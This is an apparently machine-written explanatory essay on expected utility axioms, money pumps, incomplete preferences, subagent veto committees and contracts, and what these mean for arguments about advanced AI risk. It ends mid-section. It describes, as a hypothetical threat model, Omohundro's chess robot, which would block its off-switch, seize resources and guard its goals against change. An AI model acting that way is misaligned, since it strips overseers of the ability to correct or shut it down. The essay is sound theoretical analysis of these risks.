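# Ideal agents that do not maximise expected utility, and what they change in the case for AI risk

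## Expected utility and the argument from coherence to AI risk

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Economists use it to model consumers and investors, and philosophers debate it as a theory of rational choice. Since about 2007, some researchers have used it to predict how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would behave. They picture an advanced AI as a system that scores every outcome on a single scale and takes the action with the highest average score. They infer that such a system would gather resources and resist shutdown, even if its makers gave it a goal that looks harmless.

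The inference depends on the agent having a single scale, but an agent can pursue outcomes without one. For example, a committee that acts only when all its members agree has aims and acts on them, but it may have no common measure of what its members want. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will have a single scale therefore needs to give a reason. The usual reason is that an agent without one will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, and that mathematicians have proved this.

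### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A consequentialist agent chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. (In moral philosophy, the word instead refers to a view about right and wrong.) The agent strictly prefers X to Y when it ranks X above Y, and weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. Since few actions have a certain result, expected utility theory deals with preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, catching the late train might give a 90% chance of reaching the meeting on time and a 10% chance of missing it.

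A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here the lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Yudkowsky's introduction to the subject, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), illustrates the sum with fruit. An apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. An agent with one apple can trade it for a coin flip that gives an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so a maximiser trades. Only the relative values matter, so doubling every number would not change any choice.

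An expected utility maximiser is an agent that chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. It need not calculate expected utilities or store any numbers.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The statements of the axioms below follow *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT).

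- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other. A house-hunter with complete preferences, shown any two houses, either ranks one higher or counts them as exactly equal.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
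- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it keeps that preference when the same chance of some third thing dilutes both. Someone who would rather win a bicycle than a radio would also rather have a one-in-ten chance of the bicycle than a one-in-ten chance of the radio.
- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who prefers $100 to $50, and $50 to a broken arm, would swap a sure $50 for $100 with a small enough risk of the broken arm, and would refuse the swap if the risk were large.

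The "only if" matters for everything that follows. An agent that breaks even one of the four has no utility function that represents it.

### Money pumps

The classic reason for an agent to obey the axioms is that violating them can expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together form a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated when another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

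Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The cook then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner now has the original slice and one cent less, which is worse by the diner's own standards than keeping that slice from the start. If each of the three preferences is worth a cent to the diner, the cook can charge for every swap and take three cents each time around the cycle.

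Cyclic preferences can lead an agent to waste resources even without a swindler. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who will burn time and fuel driving in a circle. The money pump is an argument only against the cycle, and does not settle which ranking the diner or the driver should adopt.

A similar pump exists against violations of independence. It starts from a finding known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices: if $0 has utility 0, the first requires u($1m) > 0.9·u($5m), and the second requires 0.45·u($5m) > 0.5·u($1m), which is the same inequality the other way round. Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch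 and a coin. The switch selects between the two prizes in the first pair and starts on the certain million. In a minute a coin will land, and on heads the player gets nothing at all. Before the flip, then, the player faces the second pair, and pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. The coin comes up tails. The player now faces the first pair, and pays another cent to move the switch back. Two cents have gone and the switch is where it began. (The pump does assume that the player decides afresh once the coin has landed, and does not simply stick to a plan.)

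Continuity is harder to defend by arguing that agents who violate it expose themselves to a sure loss. An agent that tolerates no risk of some disaster, however small, will pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of it, and another cent to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. The agent gets the reduction in risk that it pays for, so it suffers no sure loss, though its choices may look foolish.

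### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness is the axiom newcomers are most likely to accept without question. An agent repeatedly offered X or Y will always choose X, always choose Y, or sometimes choose each, and in the last case it seems natural to call the agent indifferent. Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference in two ways, and that we can distinguish them by adding a dollar to one option. An indifferent agent will then prefer the option with the dollar, whereas an agent that lacks a preference in the other way may still have none.

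An agent's lack of preference between two options counts as indifference when any small change to the value of one option breaks the tie. For example, an agent may have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If one pot gains a bill, the agent prefers that pot, and if it loses a bill instead, the agent prefers the other.

Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. Again the agent prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the egg, the agent may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, although it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains when either option is slightly improved, and an agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent this pattern. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the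 egg with the dollar would have higher utility than the album, and the agent would have to prefer it.

An agent that is forced to choose between two options may still have a preferential gap between them, meaning that it neither prefers one nor values them equally. It can then choose arbitrarily, just as it can between two options it values equally.

### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought these ideas into the discussion of AI risk. In his talk *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the architecture of von Neumann's economic agent. He expected AI to go further in that direction than people or firms do, because competitors in markets and in biological evolution punish only the irrationalities they have found and can exploit. A system that inspects its own design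 can look for every vulnerability it might have, including those nobody has exploited yet, and will have an incentive to remove them where this does not take too many resources. He held that the limit of this process is an expected utility maximiser.

Yudkowsky's essay broadened the argument by presenting the pizza case as one instance of a large family of theorems, all of which link some kind of self-defeating behaviour to the lack of some kind of consistency. One of his examples shows how prices can arise only from a dislike of waste. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges can explain all her trades, and they leave her with three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. Yudkowsky argues that if a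 trader never wastes fruit in this way, an observer must be able to infer consistent relative values from the trades, and that utility is only a common unit for those values.

Thornley puts the resulting argument in three lines:

1. There are theorems on which any agent that one cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
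3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky concedes that a real advanced AI would fall short of perfect coherence, which usually takes too much computation. He adds that humans might be unable to spot where a much more intelligent system falls short, in which case it would still look coherent to them.

The argument needs a further step to show that expected utility maximisers would be dangerous. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, lists tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them, and his running example is a robot built to play chess. Suppose its utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 600 more if it keeps running and none if someone turns it off. Then any way of keeping people away from the switch that loses it fewer than 600 wins has a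 higher expected utility than allowing the shutdown. The robot would also seek more matter, energy, space and time, because these help with almost any goal, and a utility function that counts only chess wins gives no weight to whoever owned them before. It would protect its utility function from changes too, since a future self with other goals would win fewer games. Agents with very different final goals would therefore seek the same means, a pattern that later writers call instrumental convergence.

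This step needs a claim about what the agent's utility function covers, as well as the fact that the agent maximises it. It works for the chess robot because the robot's utility depends on future games. Some utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, so the claim about what the function covers needs separate support. The case may also be possible to make without utility theory. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces it to the remark that a system whose goal is good chess should try to stay switched on, because it plays no chess when it is off. This version mentions only a goal and a means to it.

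### What the cited theorems assume

In his post, Thornley checks whether the theorems exist by comparing the results that AI safety writers had cited as "coherence theorems" with what the argument needs them to prove. The table lists each result's assumptions and conclusion.

| Result | What it starts from | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Given probabilities; preferences that satisfy the four axioms | A utility function whose expectation the agent maximises |
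| Savage | Axioms on preferences, completeness and transitivity among them | A utility function, plus probabilities read off the agent's preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences over propositions, again with completeness and transitivity | A utility function and probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets at the odds its beliefs imply | Unless its beliefs obey the probability axioms and it updates them by the standard rule, a set of bets exists on which it must lose |
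| Cox | Axioms on degrees of belief | Beliefs that behave like probabilities |
| Complete class (Abraham Wald) | Complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that rules no circumstances out |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. None of them involves dominated strategies. Completeness is one of the axioms, so the theorems cannot be a reason to accept it.

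Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but the fault they expose lies in the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky's example is a bettor who gives heads a 60% chance and tails 70%. For one apple, this bettor can buy a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. The bettor values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, accepts, and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. Correcting the probabilities prevents this loss, but an agent with flawless beliefs can still have a gap between the egg and the album. Cox's theorem doesn't rule out that gap either, because it isn't about preferences.

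The complete class theorem comes closest to the result the argument needs, because it links dominated policies to expected utility. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, though he says he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. However, Wald's notion of one policy doing better than another assumes that the agent can compare their outcomes in every set of circumstances. Where the agent's preferences have a gap, it cannot make that comparison, and the theorem does not apply.

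The same obstacle lies behind each of these failures. A strategy is dominated only if the agent prefers some alternative to it, and an agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither. If it takes the album when it could have had the egg, it is no worse off by its own preferences. A gap can therefore leave the agent worse off only over a sequence of choices, and whether it does depends on how the agent chooses at each step. The theorems do not establish how it chooses, so that has to be assumed separately.

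Thornley found the same error in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which he takes to be the origin of the claim. Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness, and so treated the absence of cycles as equivalent to transitivity, which is a stronger condition. An agent that strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a preferential gap between X and Z, violates transitivity without having a cycle.

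The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since tried to close the gap in the argument. His 2022 book offers money-pump arguments for all four axioms, though the one for completeness needs a substantive assumption about sequences of choices. The other three arguments assume completeness, as Thornley points out, so they fail too if completeness does.

### The name and the substance

Many comments under the post were about its title. Several readers objected that the theorems are real, that they concern coherence in any ordinary sense, and that Thornley had excluded them by choosing a narrow definition. One compared this to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some voting systems escape the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Yudkowsky's own formula is much looser than Thornley's definition: an agent that avoids harming itself in some sense X has some consistency property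 Y.

On that reading, coherence theorems exist, and a small one takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible swap of one state of the world for another, positive if it would pay for the swap and negative if it would demand payment. Suppose also that no closed loop of swaps ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the three swaps would form a loop that costs it money. This result can fairly be called a coherence theorem, because it derives a kind of consistency from the absence of a sure loss, but it falls far short of showing that the agent has a utility function.

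That distance is Thornley's point, and it does not depend on terminology. He told his critics they could use the term however they liked. Some theorems meet a loose definition, but they do not support the conclusion about advanced AI. A theorem that met the strict definition would support it, but none exists. One critic doubted that anyone had ever held the strong view, since a very powerful AI could easily be incoherent about some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent not maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. None of the six results establishes this weaker claim.

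The argument survives if its first premise states completeness as a condition on the agents it covers. Its defenders must then show that advanced AI will have complete preferences, and the commenters disagreed about whether it will. One found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete case of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another offered three candidates: a system that would need too many resources to rank everything, a system that learns its values from people and copies the gaps in their preferences, and a system trained to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations.

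Another objector thought that an advanced AI capable of reflection would think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which was worth more. That would help only if the agent had a ranking it had yet to discover. If it still has no preference when a dollar is added to one of the options, that is at least some sign that there is no ranking to find.

Some comments gave a more modest defence of the old picture. Expected utility maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, and filling in the missing comparisons turns an agent with incomplete preferences into one with complete preferences. Someone who built the most powerful agent possible, with little understanding of how it worked, might well end up with something close to a maximiser. Thornley's audit is compatible with this defence. It rejects the claim that advanced AI must become a maximiser to avoid sure loss, but leaves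 open how likely it is to become one for other reasons.

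## One agent modelled as a committee with vetoes

Predicting what an agent without a utility function will do still requires some description of it. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. An agent with an ordinary utility function is a committee of one. Wentworth wanted this wider model because evolution and market competition weed out systems that waste resources, but usually don't select for or against preferences that depend on a system's past.

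### Two toppings and two vetoes

Wentworth's example is an agent that chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It keeps whichever of pepperoni or mushroom it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth for free.

We can also model the agent as two subagents, which are parts of the agent with their own goals. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so each pizza has a pair of scores: cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1). The subagents form a veto committee, which changes the current state only if no member objects. A member objects to any change that would lower its own score.

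| Swap | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese → pepperoni | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | Accepts |
| Cheese → mushroom | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | Accepts |
| Cheese → both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | Accepts |
| Pepperoni → both | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | Accepts |
| Mushroom → both | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Accepts |
| Pepperoni → mushroom | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | Refuses |
| Mushroom → pepperoni | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Refuses |

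The five remaining swaps are the accepted ones in reverse. Each would lower some member's score by a point, so the committee refuses them, and its choices match the agent's in every case. No two pizzas have the same pair of scores, so every swap the committee accepts raises at least one score and lowers none. No series of such swaps can therefore bring it back to the pizza it started with.

The four pizzas alone do not quite rule out a utility function. An agent maximising utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would make the same choices, except that it would be willing to swap pepperoni for mushroom for free, and a tiny fee for trading would remove that difference. Now suppose there is a fifth pizza, double pepperoni, with scores of (2, 0). The committee will trade pepperoni for double pepperoni, but it will not trade mushroom for either of them, in either direction. No single utility function fits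 this pattern, for the same reason as with the egg and the album.

Wentworth considers a simpler repair, which is to fill in the missing ranking arbitrarily. If an agent's preferences contain no cycle, we can number its options so that whenever it prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But the numbering works equally well with pepperoni and mushroom exchanged, and choosing one version treats the agent as if it had a preference between them that we had yet to discover. The committee has no such preference and is disposed to keep whichever of the two it already has.

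### How many members a committee needs

Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. One way to do this is to have one member for each option. The member for option X gives a score of 1 to X and to everything the agent prefers to X, and 0 to everything else. If the agent prefers Y to Z, it also prefers Y to everything it ranks below Z, so a move from Z to Y lowers nobody's score. If the agent does not prefer Y to Z, the member for Z scores Z at 1 and Y at 0, and vetoes the move.

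The construction needs transitive preferences, so Wentworth defines the agent as preferring B to A whenever a chain of preferred swaps leads from A to B.

This method would use four members for the four pizzas, but two are enough. One is too few, because a single member would either prefer pepperoni or mushroom and accept one of the swaps, or score them equally and accept both. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it, which is two here.

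A third topping raises the number of members needed to three. Suppose that the agent also values olives, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. The agent will not trade a pepperoni pizza for one with mushroom and olives, so some member must score pepperoni above mushroom with olives. For the same reason, some member must score mushroom above pepperoni with olives. Adding a topping never lowers a member's score, so the first member must also score pepperoni above mushroom alone, and the second must score mushroom above pepperoni alone. They must therefore be different members. The same argument applies to olives, so each topping needs a different member. When there are infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite too.

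### Path dependence and hidden state

The pizza agent's choice depends on what it is holding. Wentworth applies the same idea to agents whose choices depend on how they reached their current situation. A traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we describe the traveller's situation only by the current city, the preference seems to reverse for no reason.

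Wentworth solves this by splitting each city into two states, one for each route. The traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming through Washington, and Boston to New York after coming through Philadelphia. No move leads from "New York, via Philadelphia" to "New York, via Washington", so the traveller has no preference between them and stays put. The route is hidden state, an internal variable that affects later choices but is invisible to an observer who sees only the city.

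Two subagents can reproduce this pattern as well:

| State | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, via Washington | 0 | 2 |
| New York, via Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York, via Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston, via Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

The members agree about the better city on each route and disagree only about which route to have taken.

Wentworth notes that one can always add hidden state to account for path dependence. But adding it freely can also hide waste. Omohundro's driver burns fuel going round from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back, yet there is no cycle if "Memphis after one lap" counts as a different state from "Memphis at the start". We can therefore use the model to identify waste only if we require some independent reason for treating two states as different.

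Wentworth's main example, financial markets, offers such a reason. They are the standard case of a system that outsiders cannot reliably take money from. But he argues that a market has no utility function in general, because the distribution of wealth among its traders is hidden state. That distribution affects the market's choices and depends on the trades it has already made.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) illustrates the claim with two traders, Alice and Bob. If a trader has p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m), so Alice ranks her holdings by p²m and Bob ranks his by pm². Soares's figures change the total stock of goods as well as who owns them, and they do not support the single market price he assigns. The point is easier to see with a fixed stock.

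Suppose the market holds 10 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 6 peppers for 5 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, her utility p²m rises from 1,000 to 16² × 5 = 1,280, and the market accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, his utility pm² falls from 1,000 to 16 × 5² = 400, and the market refuses. The total goods before and after the trade are the same in both cases, so no utility function over those totals can produce both answers. The outsider still cannot money-pump the market, because every trade needs the consent of whoever gives something up.

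Economists study the same problem when they ask whether a group has a representative agent. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, define this as an agent whose preferences over aggregate outcomes correspond to a weighted average of the individuals' utilities. They find that such an agent exists only under strong restrictions, including that each person's utility is linear in what that person receives. They point out that logarithmic utilities, like Alice's and Bob's, do not meet this condition. Their definition is narrower than Wentworth's claim, since a group with no representative agent in this sense could still have some other utility function. A single consumer can also reproduce a market's demand in some cases where everyone's share of income stays fixed, but that consumer's preferences may change when the shares do.

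Soares objects that Wentworth has described the outcomes too coarsely. A market may value "Alice gains peppers" differently from "Bob gains peppers", and once an outcome specifies who owns what, the distribution of wealth is no longer hidden. That removes the path dependence but leaves the preferential gaps. The market refuses a trade in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, because Alice refuses it. It also refuses a trade in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms, because Bob does. The committee therefore still needs two members under the richer description, unless Alice and Bob can find a way to share the gains.

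### Lotteries and sets of utility functions

The outcomes in all of Wentworth's examples are known with certainty, and he called the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved part of it. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that a person can always say which of two alternatives is better. They suggested that without this assumption, utility would have many dimensions, but they did not work out the theory.

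Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not require an agent to compare every pair of options. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as an ideal. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble to cocoa if the chances were 25% coffee and 75% tea, yet be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the preference switches. Aumann did not consider this irrational. His theory keeps a single utility function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference. This is Wentworth's weak utility function, extended to lotteries. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, but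 that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

A weak utility function leaves out information. Adding the two members' scores for each pizza gives such a function: cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 1, both 2, double pepperoni 2. Someone relying on these sums would expect the agent to trade mushroom for double pepperoni, but the committee refuses that trade.

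Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this loss by keeping the whole set of utility functions. Their theorem assumes that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets, as does any sum of money between two fixed limits. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself. Such preferences satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q:

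the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected value of u under the lottery p. The agent prefers p to another lottery only when p's expected value is at least as high under every function in U and higher under at least one. If all the functions in U rank lotteries alike, the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

A coin flip between pepperoni and mushroom is worth 0.5 to each member of the pizza committee. A 60% chance of both toppings with a 40% chance of plain cheese is worth 0.6 to each, so the committee prefers that gamble. It will not give up a pepperoni pizza for either gamble, since the pepperoni member's score would fall from 1 to 0.5 or 0.6. Only the order of each member's scores mattered when outcomes were known for sure, but with lotteries the distances between the scores matter too.

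The idea that the functions might belong to different people also predates Wentworth's essay. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002) is a draft of the theorem that circulated under the pseudonym Manolo. One motive it gives is that a decision maker may really be several agents with different objectives, as in coalitional bargaining.

The theorem therefore covers a committee whose members know the probabilities and differ only in what they want. It falls short of what Wentworth hoped for in two ways. He wanted to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent, but the theorem assumes transitivity, independence and continuity. It also ranks lotteries without reference to any current state, so it has no path dependence or rule for staying put. The committee may also be much larger, since even four possible prizes can require infinitely many utility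 functions. This is because a finite set of prizes still allows infinitely many lotteries.

### Members who disagree about probabilities

Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty the members would be Bayesian utility maximisers, each presumably with its own beliefs. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) covers the case where members share values but differ in beliefs. It drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under unknown probabilities. The resulting agent has a single utility function and a set of probability distributions, and it prefers one gamble to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

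Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and an agent's distributions put the chance of rain anywhere between 30% and 50%. If its utility is linear in money, the agent will buy the ticket for less than 30 cents and sell it for more than 50 cents, but will do neither at prices in between. Two such agents will bet against each other only if the lowest probability one gives to rain is above the highest the other gives. Bewley offers this as a reason why people who disagree so rarely bet.

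Later economists combined the two kinds of disagreement. They represent preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. This representation comes closest to Wentworth's committee of Bayesians. The proofs again start from axioms, and the proofs for this general case have mostly required a finite list of prizes.

### Keeping what one has

A preferential gap alone doesn't determine whether an agent accepts a swap. Wentworth's agent also has a rule, which is to keep what it has. Without this rule, an agent with the same preferences might swap double pepperoni for mushroom, then mushroom for ordinary pepperoni, and end up with less pepperoni than it started with. The committee avoids this by vetoing the first swap. But the rule doesn't help an agent that has no pizza yet and must choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

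Bewley calls this rule inertia, and argues that it is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it. The rule is easiest to defend when new offers come as complete surprises. The agent changes its plan only for one it prefers, and then compares later offers with the new plan, so no series of surprises can lead it back to a plan it has given up.

Offers that the agent could have foreseen are harder to handle. In one of Bewley's examples, a person borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that someone will later offer insurance. When the offer comes, the person is already committed to the loan, and buying insurance is not an improvement under every distribution, so a person who follows the inertia rule refuses. But planning from the start to borrow slightly more, and to buy a little insurance if it was offered, would have been better under every distribution,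 so inertia can be part of a dominated plan. Bewley proves that an undominated plan with inertia exists if the new opportunities are suitably independent of everything else in the agent's life.

Other economists have built theories around the same behaviour. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, generalise the standard theory of choice so that a person's current situation can affect what they choose. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, attributes incomplete preferences to people finding several utility functions reasonable, and infers that such people will give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another. A wide gap between buying and selling prices is therefore a sign of incomplete preferences, though it can also have other causes, such as trading costs.

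### Behaviour and internal parts

The committee describes an agent's choices, and an agent can fit the description without containing any members. The traveller's scores, for example, don't imply that half of the traveller wishes it had come from Philadelphia. Different sets of members can also describe the same choices. Either two or four subagents will reproduce the pizza choices, and under the theorem for lotteries one can add a member whose utility is the sum of two others without changing any preferences. An agent may also leave options unranked because it lacks information or the time to compare them.

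Wentworth makes a stronger claim about people, suggesting that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee. He bets that a full scan of a brain would reveal several separate optimisers negotiating with each other. His argument about preferences does not establish this, and he presents it as a hypothesis to test. One reader doubted that a brain would need unanimity, since a majority of its subagents might decide. Another replied that a decision can look unanimous if one counts only the subagents strong enough to block it. Coalitions can also follow decision rules that give no single member a veto.

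Predicting what the agent will do next depends partly on whether the committee's members are real parts of it. Two traders who keep vetoing each other's gains can sign a contract, which isn't possible if the members are only columns of scores. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth gave up his claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy, after Soares persuaded him that subagents would gain by contracting to complete their preferences.

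## The argument that subagents will merge into one maximiser

Nobody can money-pump a veto committee, but the committee can still miss gains that all its members want. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that capable subagents would prevent this by agreeing to give way to each other on some decisions, and that the committee would come to act like an agent with a single utility function. If he is right, an advanced AI might start with incomplete preferences but would not keep them, and the coherence argument would regain much of its force.

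In his dialogue on markets, which reconstructs a conversation with Wentworth, Soares distinguishes two standards of efficiency. A system meets the weaker standard if nobody can drain resources from it, and the stronger one if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. Alice and Bob's market meets only the weaker standard, because each vetoes a trade that would benefit the other. Soares proposes that they accept both trades, which together leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Alice then gives Bob one of the peppers, so both gain.

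That last step was impossible in Wentworth's model, because his traders could not make side payments. Soares expects traders who value the goods to try hard to find a way to make such payments, and thinks they could sometimes reach an agreement without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of two offers is coming, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1 million and Alice loses $1. Even if they cannot pay each other, both do better by agreeing now to accept whichever offer comes, since each then expects to gain about $500,000.

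### A contract over pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell turn this idea into a general argument. Their example is the two of them choosing a pizza to share, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza at a time and receive random offers to exchange it, which either can veto. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. One or the other also vetoes each reverse swap.

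As with the egg and the album, no utility function fits these choices, because it would have to give anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, yet the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some state B to a state A but has no preference between either of them and a third state C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The egg and the wedding album also fit the definition, with the egg as A, the egg plus a dollar as B, and the album as C. Any preferential gap between two options makes an agent's preferences strongly incomplete once a slightly improved version of one of them is also available.

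David and John can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can now rank all five pizzas from best to worst as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on which offers they expect. Suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy at even odds, then receives exactly one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. (These figures are an added illustration, not Wentworth and Lorell's.) If they refuse whichever offer they get, the result is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they accept it, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni at even odds, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

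Now suppose they start with anchovy three times in four. David will have to give way three times as often as John, and the simple contract makes him worse off:

| Policy | Final pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy 1/4, pepperoni 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Always swap mushroom for anchovy, but swap anchovy for pepperoni only one time in three | Anchovy 3/4, pepperoni 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

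The last row uses Wentworth and Lorell's second device, randomising the contract. When David and John sign, they draw a random number, and David gives up his veto only with probability one third. Anchovy is then exactly as likely as it was without a contract. The only change is that a one-in-four chance of mushroom becomes a one-in-four chance of pepperoni. Each of them values pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so both gain 0.25.

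The device does not require real subagents, because it works without anyone weighing anchovy against the other pizzas. A single agent with the same preferential gaps can compare the lottery it would get by refusing both swaps with the lottery in the last row, which is the same except that it has pepperoni in place of mushroom. If the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and satisfies independence, it must prefer the lottery in the last row, so it has a reason to commit to the policy that produces that lottery, or to modify itself to follow that policy. The argument for completeness therefore relies on independence, another of the four axioms.

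### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same device works for any strongly incomplete preferences over a finite set of states. For the three states in the definition, the contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p and a preference for B over C with probability q. The system enters C more often as p rises and leaves it more often as q rises.

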